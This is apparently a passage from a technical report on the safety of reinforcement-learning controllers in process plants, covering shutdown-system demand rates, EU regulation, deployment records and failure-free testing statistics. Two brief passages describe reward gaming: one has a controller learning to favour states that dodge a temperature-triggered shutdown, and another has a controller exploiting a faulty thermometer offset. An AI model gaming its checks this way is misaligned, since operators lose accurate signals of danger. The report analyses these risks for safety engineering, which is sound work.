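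The average is the right quantity here. If N is the number of demands in a year, and the shutdown system fails in a fraction p of them, then

E[hazardous events] = p × E[N]

This result is the same whether the controller causes three or four demands every year or 35 in one year out of ten. An expected-cost guarantee that keeps E[N] below a budget also keeps the expected number of hazardous events below p times that budget. A yearly chance constraint would be less useful, because it treats a year with one demand and a year with 20 as equally bad.

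The guarantee has to apply to the undiscounted number of demands on the protection system. A reactor that stays above the shutdown limit for 100 readings causes one demand, and a reactor that exceeds a lower operating limit without reaching the shutdown limit causes none.

Whether 0.0035 is low enough depends on the harm. A common classification used with IEC 61508 calls anything above one event in 1,000 years "frequent", and treats a frequent accident that kills someone as unacceptable. A company with 100 such reactors would expect a hazardous event about every three years. Further layers can reduce the figure. If operators responding to the alarm prevent nine demands in ten, and a relief device fails one time in 100, the result is

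3.5 × 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.0000035 a year

as long as all these failures are independent.

The same calculation can show that adding a learned controller to an existing plant makes it more dangerous. Suppose engineers chose the shutdown system for a conventional controller that caused one demand every ten years. A learned controller that causes 3.5 demands a year multiplies the expected number of hazardous events by 35, even though the shutdown system is unchanged.

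### More than one demand a year

A controller that causes 3.5 demands a year also changes how engineers rate the shutdown system, because IEC 61508 uses the hourly failure rate when a system faces more than one demand a year.

The reason is that faults in an idle system can stay hidden. Suppose the shutdown valve develops a dangerous fault 0.002 times a year on average, and technicians test it once a year. A fault then stays hidden for about six months, so the probability that the valve is out of action at a random moment is

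0.002 × 0.5 = 0.001

If a protection system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on demand, multiplying that chance by the number of demands gives the expected number of failures. This works well when demands are rare, because the yearly test usually finds a fault before the next demand occurs.

With 3.5 demands a year, a demand is likely to arrive before the test. That demand causes a hazardous event but also exposes the fault, which the technicians then repair. Each fault can therefore cause at most one hazardous event, so hazardous events average no more than 0.002 a year. If demands arrive at random, the average is about 0.0014, less than half the 0.0035 from the simple multiplication. At 100 demands a year, the multiplication would give 0.1, about 50 times too high.

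When demands are this frequent, the number of hazardous events depends mostly on how often the valve develops a fault. A rate of 0.002 a year is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, which is in the SIL 2 range. The simple multiplication is still correct for failures that arise separately at each demand, such as a valve that sometimes jams as it closes.

An owner can also bring the demand rate on the shutdown system back below one a year by adding a protection layer that acts before it. If operators prevent nine in ten demands, the shutdown system has to act only 0.35 times a year.

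### Failures with a common cause

The multiplication assumes that whatever caused the demand has not also disabled the shutdown system. A small exception can dominate the result. Suppose 1% of the 3.5 demands come from a faulty thermometer that the controller and the shutdown system share. The shutdown system misses all of these, so the expected number of hazardous events is

3.5 × 0.01 × 1 + 3.5 × 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.038 a year

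This is 11 times the original figure. A separate thermometer would remove most of it, while making the rest of the shutdown system perfect would remove less than a tenth.

Power supplies, compressed air for the valves and careless maintenance can cause the same problem. With a learned controller, the simulator can cause it too. If engineers used the same simulator to train the controller and choose the shutdown limit, a reaction missing from the simulator could cause the controller to overheat the reactor and also make the limit too high.

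Training can create another link between the controller and the shutdown system. If the reward penalizes shutdowns but not the dangerous conditions that cause them, the controller may learn to favor states that do not trigger the shutdown system. One example is a cold vessel full of unreacted reagent, since a shutdown system triggered by high temperature will not respond until the vessel heats up. The demand rate would then be low even as the risk grew.

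### Harm that a shutdown cannot prevent

Suppose the reactor is at 80 °C with 50% of the full charge unreacted, and reacting the full charge would raise the temperature by 100 K. If the cooling fails, the unreacted half will raise the temperature by 50 K, toward 130 °C. The shutdown system closes the feed valve at 100 °C, as designed, but the reagent already in the reactor still heats it past 120 °C.

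For this kind of demand, the effective probability of failure is 1 whatever the safety integrity level, so a more reliable valve would not help. If 2% of the 3.5 demands a year are like this, they add 0.07 hazardous events a year, 20 times the 0.0035 from the original calculation.

Some protection layers can still guard against a buildup of unreacted reagent. A large enough relief device might keep the vessel intact, and a quench tank might stop the reaction, if engineers designed them for that much reagent. An independent interlock could also apply the cooling-failure test described earlier, stopping the feed when the estimated unreacted fraction reaches its limit instead of waiting for the temperature to rise. Without such a layer, the average number of demands is a poor measure of the danger of the next dose, and the controller needs a per-action guarantee.

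### Shutdowns with risks of their own

A shutdown can also cause harm. If it cuts power to the stirrer, for example, reagent may build up and then react suddenly when the stirrer restarts. A pause can leave the vessel too cold, as it did at Huddersfield.

Suppose each shutdown and restart has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an accident. At 3.5 shutdowns a year, this adds 0.0035 accidents a year, as many as the shutdown system's own failures cause in the original calculation. Fewer demands on the shutdown system would reduce this number, but better shutdown hardware would not.

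The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), addresses the same problem for machines. It requires an emergency stop to act as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks" and, where necessary, to trigger other protective movements. Manufacturers may leave out the emergency stop if it would not reduce the risk, but may not use it as a substitute for other safeguards.

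### International standards for AI and functional safety

IEC 61508 dates from 1998 to 2000, with a second edition in 2010. A newer technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), deals with AI directly. It distinguishes using AI inside a safety function from using conventional safety functions to protect AI-controlled equipment, and also covers using AI to design safety functions.

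A learned reactor controller with an ordinary shutdown system is an example of AI-controlled equipment with conventional protection. If a neural network decided when to shut the reactor down, the AI would be part of the safety function. The report describes risk factors and methods for both arrangements, but it sets no requirements because it is a technical report.

In May 2024, ISO and IEC registered a successor, TS 22440, as a technical specification. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* covers requirements. *New Work Item Proposal*, from the British standards body BSI, describes Part 2 as guidance, and Part 3 contains examples. The scope keeps the same distinction between learned safety functions and conventional protection for AI. It also covers machine learning and, according to BSI, how security threats can affect safety.

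### The EU Machinery Regulation

According to Pilz (2023), a maker of safety equipment, the Machinery Regulation becomes mandatory on January 20, 2027. It covers assemblies with a drive system and at least one moving part, such as pumps, compressors and stirrers, so it may apply to parts of a chemical plant but not the whole process.

A European Union regulation requires that errors in the logic of any control system, learned or not, "shall not lead to hazardous situations". This resembles a worst-case guarantee, although the regulation accepts that the state of the art may not allow manufacturers to meet every objective, in which case they must come as close as possible. The regulation defines risk as a combination of the probability and the severity of harm, so a manufacturer can still use probabilities in the risk assessment. But an average violation rate would not by itself show that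 the controller's errors are harmless. The manufacturer would also have to show what prevents an error from becoming a hazard.

Machines with "self-evolving" behavior that can operate with some autonomy must also have control systems that keep them within their defined task and movement space. People must be able to correct the machine at all times. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning. A controller that retrains every day, as in the cooling plants, could keep adjusting its policy only within limits that training cannot change.

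EU law sets a stricter procedure for learned safety functions. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists safety components that use machine learning and have fully or partially self-evolving behavior among the products that need third-party assessment. Software-based safety systems in self-evolving machines must also record data about their safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.

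It is unclear whether a network that stops learning before it goes into service counts as self-evolving. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that it can, because what the network learned in training still shapes its behavior in operation. Under this interpretation, most machine learning components in machinery would face the stricter requirements. A certifier stands to gain from that, and the term "self-evolving" does not fit a fixed policy well. But the underlying concern is reasonable, since freezing a network does not make its behavior in untested states easier to predict.

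### The EU AI Act after the 2026 changes

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk, including some safety components. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component and postponed these duties. It entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley.

Under the new definition, a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A learned shutdown function clearly qualifies. A system used only to improve performance, efficiency or convenience does not, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A learned controller that saves energy in an office cooling plant would therefore normally not qualify, but one that doses reagent into a reactor could, even if the owner installed it only to raise output.

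The definition does not mention other protection layers, so it can be read in two ways when a reliable shutdown system would catch the controller's errors. A controller failure might not count as dangerous, because it endangers no one, or it might count as dangerous by itself, with the shutdown system only making harm less likely. The choice matters a great deal for process plants, where almost every hazardous controller is backed by a shutdown system.

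A safety component is high-risk only if it belongs to a product that is on the Act's list and needs third-party assessment, or to a listed use such as critical infrastructure. The duties start on December 2, 2027 for listed uses and on August 2, 2028 for products. They include risk management, quality criteria for training data, technical documentation, cybersecurity and monitoring after sale. The Act sets no maximum failure probability, so complying with it does not by itself bring a system up to any safety integrity level.

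Systems of a type already on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. The amendment does not specify whether retraining a policy counts as a significant design change.

The European Union has moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where most of the high-risk rules no longer apply directly. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by August 2, 2028. From January 2027 until the new requirements apply, manufacturers must follow only the regulation's existing rules on control systems and self-evolving behavior.

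### Government guidance on AI in operational technology

The voluntary December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners covers AI in operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. It is more specific about learned controllers than the AI Act. It advises operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, test the system away from the production plant first, and keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual control, with thresholds set in advance for switching back.

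The agencies are more cautious about safety functions. They warn that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own, and that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They add that AI systems may not meet critical infrastructure's strict safety standards, and that existing AI standards mostly suit office computing.

For AI that directly changes the control of a plant, CISA suggests using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the plant's state to decide when a person should step in. Restarting the feed after a pause would be a natural point for this.

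Returning to conventional control is a good fallback for a cooling plant, where the old controller can correct the water temperature within minutes. In a semi-batch reactor, however, the old controller takes over a vessel that already contains the reagent the learned controller added. The threshold for switching back must therefore depend on both the temperature and the amount of unreacted reagent, and the switch must happen while the cooling system can still remove the heat of reaction.

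## Results from working plants

Learned controllers have operated a distillation column, the cooling plants of two large facilities, two server rooms, an algae pond and a settling tank at a copper mine. Most published accounts come from the people who built or bought the controller. They report energy savings and describe safeguards, but give few figures on how often the safeguards activated.

In closed-loop control, the controller's output goes straight to the equipment. An advisory system only recommends a setting, and an operator decides whether to use it. A record without incidents is weaker evidence of safety for an advisory system, because operators may have rejected the recommendations that would have caused trouble.

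### The ENEOS Materials distillation column

The column at ENEOS Materials' Yokkaichi plant in Japan has the longest record of direct control. It separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. Fluctuations in the liquid level can spoil the product, and rain or snow can disturb the level by suddenly changing the outside temperature. The chemical company JSR owned the plant when the project began in August 2020 and sold this part of its business to ENEOS in April 2022.

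Plant staff had tried to automate the two valves that the learned controller now sets, but conventional control failed, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an article based on interviews at the plant.

The controller learned on a simulator. According to Yokogawa (2022), an announcement with JSR, engineers then tested it against past operating data, including periods when problems had occurred. Next, they tested it against live data and asked experienced operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. If its behavior was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear, the team went back to training, according to Control Global's report on a 2026 talk by ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura.

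For the next six months the system only made recommendations, and operators entered the ones they accepted. The published accounts do not give the number they rejected. That number would have been useful because each rejection was a case where an experienced operator disagreed with the controller before its recommendation could affect the plant.

The first test of direct control ran for 35 days (840 hours), from January 17 to February 21, 2022. Sakura said that nobody took over manually in that time and that the column made no off-specification product. Yokogawa and JSR announced, slightly less definitely, that "basically, no human intervention was required." One member of the plant's staff recalled that operators phoned several times to ask whether they could stop the controller, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of.

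According to Sakura, "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Rule-based limits restricted the controller, and the plant's existing alarms, interlocks and other safety systems remained active. Operators could switch the controller off and return to conventional operation, and the two companies had planned how to respond to a malfunction.

The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown and continued for about a year, through a seasonal temperature range of about 40 °C. The companies reported that the controller used about 40% less steam than manual control. According to a footnote in Yokogawa's 2023 announcement, the comparison covers only the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. If a column used 10 tons of steam an hour, including 2 tons to maintain the level, a 40% saving on those 2 tons would be 0.8 tons, or 8% of the total. The announcement does not give the share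 of steam used to maintain the level at Yokkaichi.

The steam saving is also relative to manual control, in which operators adjusted the valves about every 15 minutes. Any working automatic controller might have saved steam by adjusting them more often. The saving still benefits the plant, because staff had been unable to automate the valves by other means, but it does not show that reinforcement learning beats a well-designed conventional controller.

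By 2026 the system had been in routine use for more than four years, and Sakura had attributed no problems to the model. It is unclear whether the same policy ran throughout. According to the 2023 announcement, the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during the shutdown. But according to the article based on staff interviews, a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after the shutdown, and staff were still refining the model. If the policy changed, the operating hours before and after the change are evidence about different controllers.

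All these accounts come from the supplier or the customer, and Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global coverage. Both companies would benefit from a success, but ENEOS also has a strong reason to stop using a controller that causes trouble. Its four years of continued use are therefore better evidence than a press release about a short trial. The accounts do not state what the rule-based limits were, how often they changed an action, or how many alarms and shutdowns occurred while the controller was running. One interviewee put the controller's reliability at "100%", which no finite record can establish.

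### Cooling a campus and a commercial building

Luo and colleagues published much more about how their controller worked and what went wrong. It ran the cooling plants of a university campus and a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Each test lasted three months, one of them in 2021, and the learned controller alternated daily with the conventional one. It therefore had control for about 45 days at each site and, at one decision every five minutes, made about 13,000 decisions per site.

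To respect its limits on actions and readings, the controller went through these steps at each decision:

1. Generate up to 100,000 combinations of settings, all within the limits on actions.
2. Use ten neural networks to predict the energy use of each combination, and the highest or lowest value that each restricted reading would reach.
3. Discard any combination for which the average prediction plus a margin breaks a limit. The margin is one standard deviation of the ten predictions.
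4. Choose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for disagreement among the networks. In exploratory decisions, choose a promising but uncertain combination instead.

Suppose the water must stay at or below 45 °F, and the ten networks predict a peak of 44.6 °F on average. The controller adds the standard deviation of their predictions to this average. If the standard deviation is 0.3 °F, the total is 44.9 °F and the combination passes, but at 0.6 °F the total is 45.2 °F and the controller discards it.

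This margin is a backoff that grows when the networks' predictions differ more. It is fairly small. If prediction errors followed a bell curve with that standard deviation, an action right at the edge would still break the limit about 16% of the time. The predictions can also agree and all be wrong, because the networks were trained on the same data.

An early version had this kind of problem. The conventional controller had kept many settings constant for months, so the networks learned to predict the plant's readings from its state, and the proposed action had little effect on their predictions. These predictions looked accurate on past data, but a check based on them could not have distinguished good actions from bad ones. Luo and colleagues found the fault by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling engineers expected. They then limited the inputs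 to each network and trained on data from the learned controller's operation.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the controller used 13% less energy than the conventional one in the commercial building and 9% less on the campus. The team compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads, and left out the two hours after each change of controller. Engineers had tuned the conventional controller before the test, so the savings over an average plant might be larger. However, the tests took place between the warm and cool seasons, and the savings were smaller in hot weather and at high load, when the machines ran near capacity and the controller had fewer choices.

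The learned controller broke some limits on readings. Luo and colleagues report that it met them most of the time, about as often as the conventional controller did, and they chart the results for each limit at one of the two sites. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them, and the team worked with Trane, the building-systems company, to correct those limits. The team also relaxed limits that had blocked actions the conventional controller was taking. These changes were probably reasonable, but they make the violation record harder to interpret, since a reading that counted as a violation early in the test might not have counted later.

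If the controller broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount, or found no permitted action, the plant automatically returned to conventional control. Luo's team and Trane could also switch the controller off if they were uncomfortable with its recommendations. A person at Trane then had to flip a switch before the controller could resume. The building's control system separately checked each action and could change it before it reached the equipment.

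These safeguards were used in practice. Sometimes the limits conflicted and left no permitted action, and the team built tools to investigate why the learned controller had lost control of the plant. Luo and colleagues do not report how many times this happened, so readers cannot tell from the violation rate how much the learned controller depended on the conventional one to take over.

In another incident, a learned controller adapted to a faulty thermometer. One chiller's thermometer read 2 °F higher than the one on the shared supply pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which gave a reading of 45 °F on the pipe. This saved energy and was acceptable if the pipe's thermometer was correct, but if that thermometer read low, the water would have been too warm even though the readings met every limit.

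### Two server rooms in a data center

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested a controller in a commercial data center in China, in two rooms that serve a large video-sharing website. Every five minutes, the controller set the fan speed and chilled-water valve of each air-cooling unit. When it controlled all 11 units in the larger installation, it had 22 settings to choose.

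The controller learned offline, using only recorded data, with no simulator or experiments on the servers. The records covered 20 months in one room and 15 in the other. Offline learning avoids violations caused by exploration, but the controller may propose actions that the records hardly cover. Training therefore rewarded it for staying close to recorded actions and used a model of how heat moves around the room to help it generalize.

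Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) gives a similar reason for not training on live equipment: a policy learned online could breach service requirements or let the servers overheat. Meta instead used a simulator that combined recorded data with conditions its data centers had not yet experienced.

In Zhan and colleagues' system, the 25 °C limit on the air supplied to the servers entered through the reward. For each thermometer reading T, training subtracted a multiple of

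ln(1 + exp(T − 25))

This penalty is about 0.007 at 20 °C, 0.31 at 24 °C, 0.69 at 25 °C and 2.1 at 27 °C. Like any finite penalty, it discourages violations but cannot rule them out. The paper does not describe a filter that checked each action against the limit during operation.

The team reduced the risk mainly by introducing the controller gradually. Before giving it any control, they examined its proposed actions on live data. The data center's operator then let the controller run four units in each room, later six, and finally all of them, while conventional PID loops ran the rest. The software averaged each new action with the previous four. If the policy raised a fan's setting from 50% to 100%, the fan would go to 60% at first and reach 100% only after 20 minutes. Averaging reduces the effect of a single bad decision, but it also slows the response when the servers suddenly produce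 more heat.

Over more than 2,000 hours in 2024, Zhan and colleagues observed no violation of the temperature limit. They report energy savings of 14% to 21%. The largest savings came when the controller ran every unit, in tests of 24 and about 55 hours. Most of the longer tests left some units under conventional control, so the learned controller cooled a room by itself for only part of the 2,000 hours.

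The savings apply to the air-cooling units inside the rooms, not to the chillers that supply them with cold water. The units' average power fell from about 24 to 20 kilowatts in the first room and from about 37 to 30 in the second. The servers used around 550 to 620 kilowatts, so the saving was about 1% of their consumption. The team found no noticeable change in the chilled-water system, which suggests that the controller did not simply move the energy use elsewhere.

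The main comparison used two days of conventional control in May, but the tests with every unit ran in October and November. Zhan and colleagues matched the server loads, and separate comparisons just before and after the controller took over also showed a clear fall in energy use. Alternating the controllers daily, as Luo and colleagues did, would have given a more reliable figure.

In a pair of 14-day tests, the learned controller and PID control both kept the air below 25 °C, so the learned controller's clean temperature record does not show that it was safer. A smaller experiment, on a test rig with 22 servers and a stricter limit of 22 °C, is more informative about the risk. Zhan and colleagues' controller had no violations in six-hour tests at three levels of load, but two other learned controllers exceeded the limit. The choice of learning method therefore affected whether real equipment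 stayed within the limit, although the tests were short.

Several of the researchers worked for Global Data Solutions, which also helped fund the study. The paper does not report how often anyone overrode the controller or what would have happened automatically if the air had become too warm.

### Google's earlier data centers

A widely repeated claim is that Google used AI to cut its cooling energy use by 40%. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), that figure dates from 2016 and concerned neural-network recommendations, so it describes an advisory system. The paper also reports later criticism that the claim lacked peer review and could not be reproduced.

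Sources also disagree about whether Google's data centers are an example of reinforcement learning in use. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* declines to count them without a public primary source showing that the controller used reinforcement learning rather than predictive control. In 2018, Google published a data-center cooling method based on model predictive control. But Luo and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google and DeepMind, call their own method reinforcement learning and describe it as similar to the one that controlled cooling in Google's data centers.

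Part of the disagreement is about terminology. A program that learns to predict energy use over the next 15 minutes, then searches for the best action, has features of both methods. Safety depends less on what the program is called than on whether its predictions are right and what happens when they are wrong. Google's figure adds little on either point because it measures energy savings and doesn't count violations.

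Evidence for learned cooling control is still generally limited. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, concludes that deployment evidence "has not kept pace with algorithmic sophistication".

### An algae reactor, a mine and a second distillation column

In *Reinforcement learning meets bioprocess control through behaviour cloning*, Gil, Del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) tested a learned controller on an open photobioreactor in Almería, Spain. The reactor is a shallow, 80-square-meter loop of water in which a paddlewheel circulates microalgae. In sunlight, the algae take up carbon dioxide, which raises the water's pH. The controller injected carbon dioxide to bring the pH back to 8. Every ten seconds, it chose a flow between 0 and 10 liters a minute.

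The controller first learned by imitating an ordinary PID controller, using four days of data from the real reactor. It then ran the reactor for eight days in June 2025 and retrained at the end of each day on the data collected. To keep a day of unusual data from changing the policy too much, the team limited each retraining to 50 passes, compared with 4,000 in the initial training.

Gil and colleagues report that the test confirmed the method's robustness and reliability. Their main figures, an 8% smaller control error and 54% less adjustment of the gas flow than with PID control, come from a three-day simulation, not the real reactor. The simulation was reasonably demanding because the controller trained on April weather and ran on November weather, but it cannot show how the real reactor would have behaved under PID control in the same eight days.

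The gas flow could not leave its permitted range, but the pH had only a target in the reward. A separate rule switched the controller off when sunlight was weak. This rule also helps safety, because algae remove little carbon dioxide in the dark, so an excess would take longer to disappear.

A learned controller at a copper mine ran a paste thickener, a tank in which solids settle out of a slurry. *Controlling Partially Observed Industrial System Based on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the controller reduced the error in the concentration of the material leaving the tank by more than 12% compared with other controllers. Like the data-center controller, it learned from records of an imperfect existing policy. The error measures how closely the plant followed its target, which matters for quality, but it does not measure how often the tank came near a safety limit.

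The second distillation column is a dividing-wall column, whose internal wall lets it do work that would normally need two columns. In their survey of process engineering, Bloor and colleagues describe a temperature controller that Park and colleagues developed for an industrial column of this kind. The controller learned from historical data on manual operation and then adjusted itself online "for real-world deployment". The survey does not give the duration of any direct control, the safeguards or the violations. It is therefore unclear whether the controller moved the valves itself, so the case cannot count as evidence of safe closed-loop operation.

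### What kept the plants within their limits

The table compares the four cases with the most detailed published accounts.

| Plant | Limits on the controller's settings | Limits on the plant's readings | Return to other control |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS distillation column | Rule-based limits | Alarms, interlocks and existing safety systems | Operators can switch the controller off |
| Campus and commercial building | 59 limits, guaranteed by the software | 24 limits, predicted by neural networks | Automatic after a large violation or if no action is permitted, and manual at any time |
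| Two server rooms | Ranges for fan speeds and valve openings | Penalty during training | Not described |
| Algae reactor | Gas flow of 0 to 10 liters a minute | Penalty for missing the pH target | Controller off in weak sunlight |

In every case, the only firm guarantee covered the settings. None of the accounts gives a proven expected-cost guarantee or chance constraint for the plant's readings, or describes a certified safe set. Luo and colleagues came closest to a per-action guarantee, because their controller checked each action before carrying it out. But the check relied on learned predictions that covered only the next 15 minutes, and there was no proof that a safe action would still exist at the end of that time.

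These deployments therefore made little visible use of the methods that researchers have studied most in simulation. The engineers instead restricted what the controller could change, introduced it in stages, and kept a conventional controller or safety system ready. Unlike a mathematical guarantee, these older measures do not depend on a correct model of the plant, though the conventional controller must still be able to recover the plant.

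### Refusals, interventions and near misses

None of the accounts of the ENEOS column, the two cooling plants or the server rooms includes a count of refused actions, manual interventions or near misses. Luo and colleagues describe the kinds of event that led to a return to conventional control, and the ENEOS staff mention nervous phone calls, but neither says how often these happened.

Counts of interventions matter because two controllers with no violations can behave very differently. Suppose each makes 10,000 decisions. The first never triggers a safeguard, while the second proposes 200 actions that the rule-based limits have to change, and operators switch it off five times. A report of "no violations" would be accurate for both, but the second plant would be at risk if its safeguards had a gap.

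An owner also needs to know how often the controller triggers the shutdown system, but none of these deployments has a published figure. A company's report of zero shutdowns would also be useful if it included the number of operating hours.

Successful trials are also more likely to be published. A company that abandons a trial after two weeks has little reason to announce it, so the published cases probably overstate how well learned controllers do in an average plant. Engineers could correct some of this bias by registering each trial before it starts and reporting the outcome either way.

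### Did any controller take irreversible actions?

Most of the actions in these deployments were easy to correct. If a valve on the ENEOS column lets the level drift, the controller can move the valve back. If a fan is too slow, the controller can speed it up, provided the servers do not overheat first. Mistakes could still cost money, spoil product or interrupt a website, but the controllers had many chances to detect them.

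The clearest exception is switching off a chiller in Luo and colleagues' plants, which could be temporarily irreversible. To protect the machines, a chiller could not turn on and off more than once every two hours. If the controller stopped one just before a hot afternoon, it might be unable to restart it in time to keep the building cool.

The neural networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, which was too short for deciding how many chillers to run. Engineers instead wrote rules for that decision, based on historical data and their knowledge of what was safe, and the learned controller chose the other settings for that number of chillers. The team made this change to simplify learning, but it is also sensible for safety, because the one decision that feedback could not quickly correct no longer depended on a short-range learned prediction.

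Injecting carbon dioxide into the algae reactor is the action most like dosing a reagent. The controller can stop the flow but cannot remove gas it has already injected, so it has to wait for the algae to use it. The doses were small, at most about 1.7 liters of gas per decision, and the controller read the pH again ten seconds later. But it regulated the pH at the far end of the channel from the injection point, so several more doses could follow before the reading reflected the first. A separate limit on the total gas injected during that delay would address this problem.

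None of the accounts describes a learned controller feeding a reactor that could run away. That may change, because staff at the ENEOS plant said they would like to use the same kind of controller in the polymerization plant downstream, which they expect to be difficult. If monomer can build up there faster than it reacts, the four years of experience with the distillation column would be a poor guide, because the column's controller could always move its valves back.

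## What testing can show about failure rates

A learned controller can run for months without failing and still have a failure rate too high for a dangerous process. How much a failure-free record shows about that rate depends mostly on the record's length. In the calculations below, a failure is any event the engineers decide to count, such as a violation or a demand on the shutdown system.

### A record without failures

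Suppose a controller fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, and one hour's result does not affect the next. The chance of n hours in a row without a failure is then

(1 − λ)ⁿ ≈ e^(−λn)

This chance is 5% when λn = ln 20, which is about 3. At any higher rate, a clean record of this length would be even less likely. The 95% upper limit on the rate after n failure-free hours is therefore

3/n per hour

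The first test of direct control at ENEOS lasted 840 hours, which gives an upper limit of 0.0036 failures per hour, or 31 a year. A controller that failed every 12 days on average would have had about a 5% chance of completing that test without a failure. The 2,000 hours without a temperature violation in the two server rooms give an upper limit of 0.0015 per hour, or 13 a year.

Four years of continuous running (35,040 hours) lowers the limit to about 0.000085 per hour, or one failure every 16 months. Applying this figure to ENEOS is generous, because it assumes that the same controller ran the whole time and that the published accounts would have mentioned any failure.

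To show that the failure rate is below one in ten million per hour, a plant would have to run for 30 million hours, or about 3,400 years, without a failure. A company with 100 identical plants could do it in about 34 years. A single failure would raise the upper limit on the rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of hours run, so the plants would have to run for longer.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95% means a controller with a rate above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of producing such a clean record. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the limit.

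Two papers from 1993 are the classic statements of the problem. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that is allowed to fail in at most one of a billion ten-hour missions. Testing one copy until its first failure would take over a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

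Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a clean record implies about the future. For an observer with no prior belief about the failure rate, the probability of getting through another t hours after n failure-free hours is

n / (n + t)

After 840 clean hours, the chance of a further year without a failure is only about 9%. After four clean years it is 80%.

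### Adding other evidence

Engineers usually have some evidence about a controller before it runs the plant, such as design reviews and simulations. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that such evidence helps, but concluded that claims of very high reliability need very strong prior evidence. Zhao and colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference to include prior evidence without overstating it. Engineers state only the beliefs they can justify, and the method finds the least favorable conclusion compatible with those beliefs.

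Suppose the requirement is at most one failure in 10,000 hours. Before the trial, the engineers are 90% confident that the controller is ten times better than that, with at most one failure in 100,000 hours. In the worst case, the remaining 10% of their belief falls on rates just above the requirement, where a clean record is hardest to tell apart from a good controller's. After n failure-free hours, the odds that the controller meets the requirement are at least

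9 × e^(0.00009n) to 1

Starting from 90% confidence, the engineers would need about 8,300 hours of testing to reach 95%, or odds of 19 to 1. The simple 3/n bound would require 30,000 hours. Most of the reduction comes from the prior evidence, since the engineers would need about 32,700 hours if they started at only 50% confidence. An 840-hour test would raise their confidence only from 90% to 90.7%.

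The method is useful for modest requirements, but its result is only as reliable as the evidence for the initial 90%. Zhao and colleagues also accept that some reliability targets will remain too high to verify in practice. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) extends the approach and derives worst-case probabilities that software will keep operating without failure.

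### Counting simulated runs

In a simulator, the natural unit is a complete run, such as one batch. If a share p of runs fail, the chance that N independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ᴺ. To show with 99.9% confidence that p is below 1%, this chance must be at most 0.001 when p is 1%:

0.99ᴺ ≤ 0.001

This requires 688 runs without a failure. For a limit of one in a million, the number is about 6.9 million.

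Raising the confidence level takes fewer extra runs than tightening the limit on the failure rate. Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence raises the number of runs needed from 299 to 688, while going from a limit of 1% to 0.1% multiplies it by ten. At 95% confidence, the 50 clean batches of Brandner and Lucia's recipe-based controllers show only that a controller fails in fewer than 5.8% of simulated batches. Mowbray and colleagues' 500 clean runs give a limit of 0.6%.

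Simulators can make very long tests practical because industrial controllers act slowly. Thirty million hours at one decision every 15 minutes is 120 million decisions. If each decision takes a tenth of a second to simulate, the test takes about 139 days on one computer, or less than two days on 100.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject after 20 years and noted that cheaper computing had made far more testing feasible. The limit on what the tests can show then comes from other doubts, such as whether the test set-up is realistic and whether the program that judges each run can recognize a failure. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the simulator omits a reaction that would make one real batch in 100 fail. That possibility alone contributes 1 in 10,000 to the probability that a real batch fails, however many simulated runs succeed.

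### Validating a neural controller

The simple count has three practical drawbacks. One failed run ruins the test, and every run counts only as a pass or a fail. An engineer who tests several controllers is also more likely to be misled by a lucky result. *Probabilistic performance validation of deep learning-based robust NMPC controllers* (Karg, Alamo and Lucia, 2021) addresses all three.

They give each run a score, such as the largest amount by which the system passed its limit. A negative score is the remaining margin at the closest approach. They test M controllers on the same N runs, set aside the k worst runs of each, and take the worst remaining score. With confidence 1 − δ, no controller has a probability above ε of doing worse than its own remaining score, provided that

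N ≥ (1/ε) × (k + ln(M/δ) + √(2k × ln(M/δ)))

The number of candidate controllers has little effect because it appears only inside a logarithm. But the engineers must choose the candidates before drawing the test runs. If they adjust a controller to fix its failures and retest it on the same runs, the guarantee no longer applies.

The case study was a simulated kite that tows a boat. The kite pulls hardest when it flies low, but it must stay at least 100 meters up. The controller was a neural network trained to imitate a form of model predictive control, so it was not a learned controller in this report's sense. The test would work the same way for one, though, because it requires only the results of the runs.

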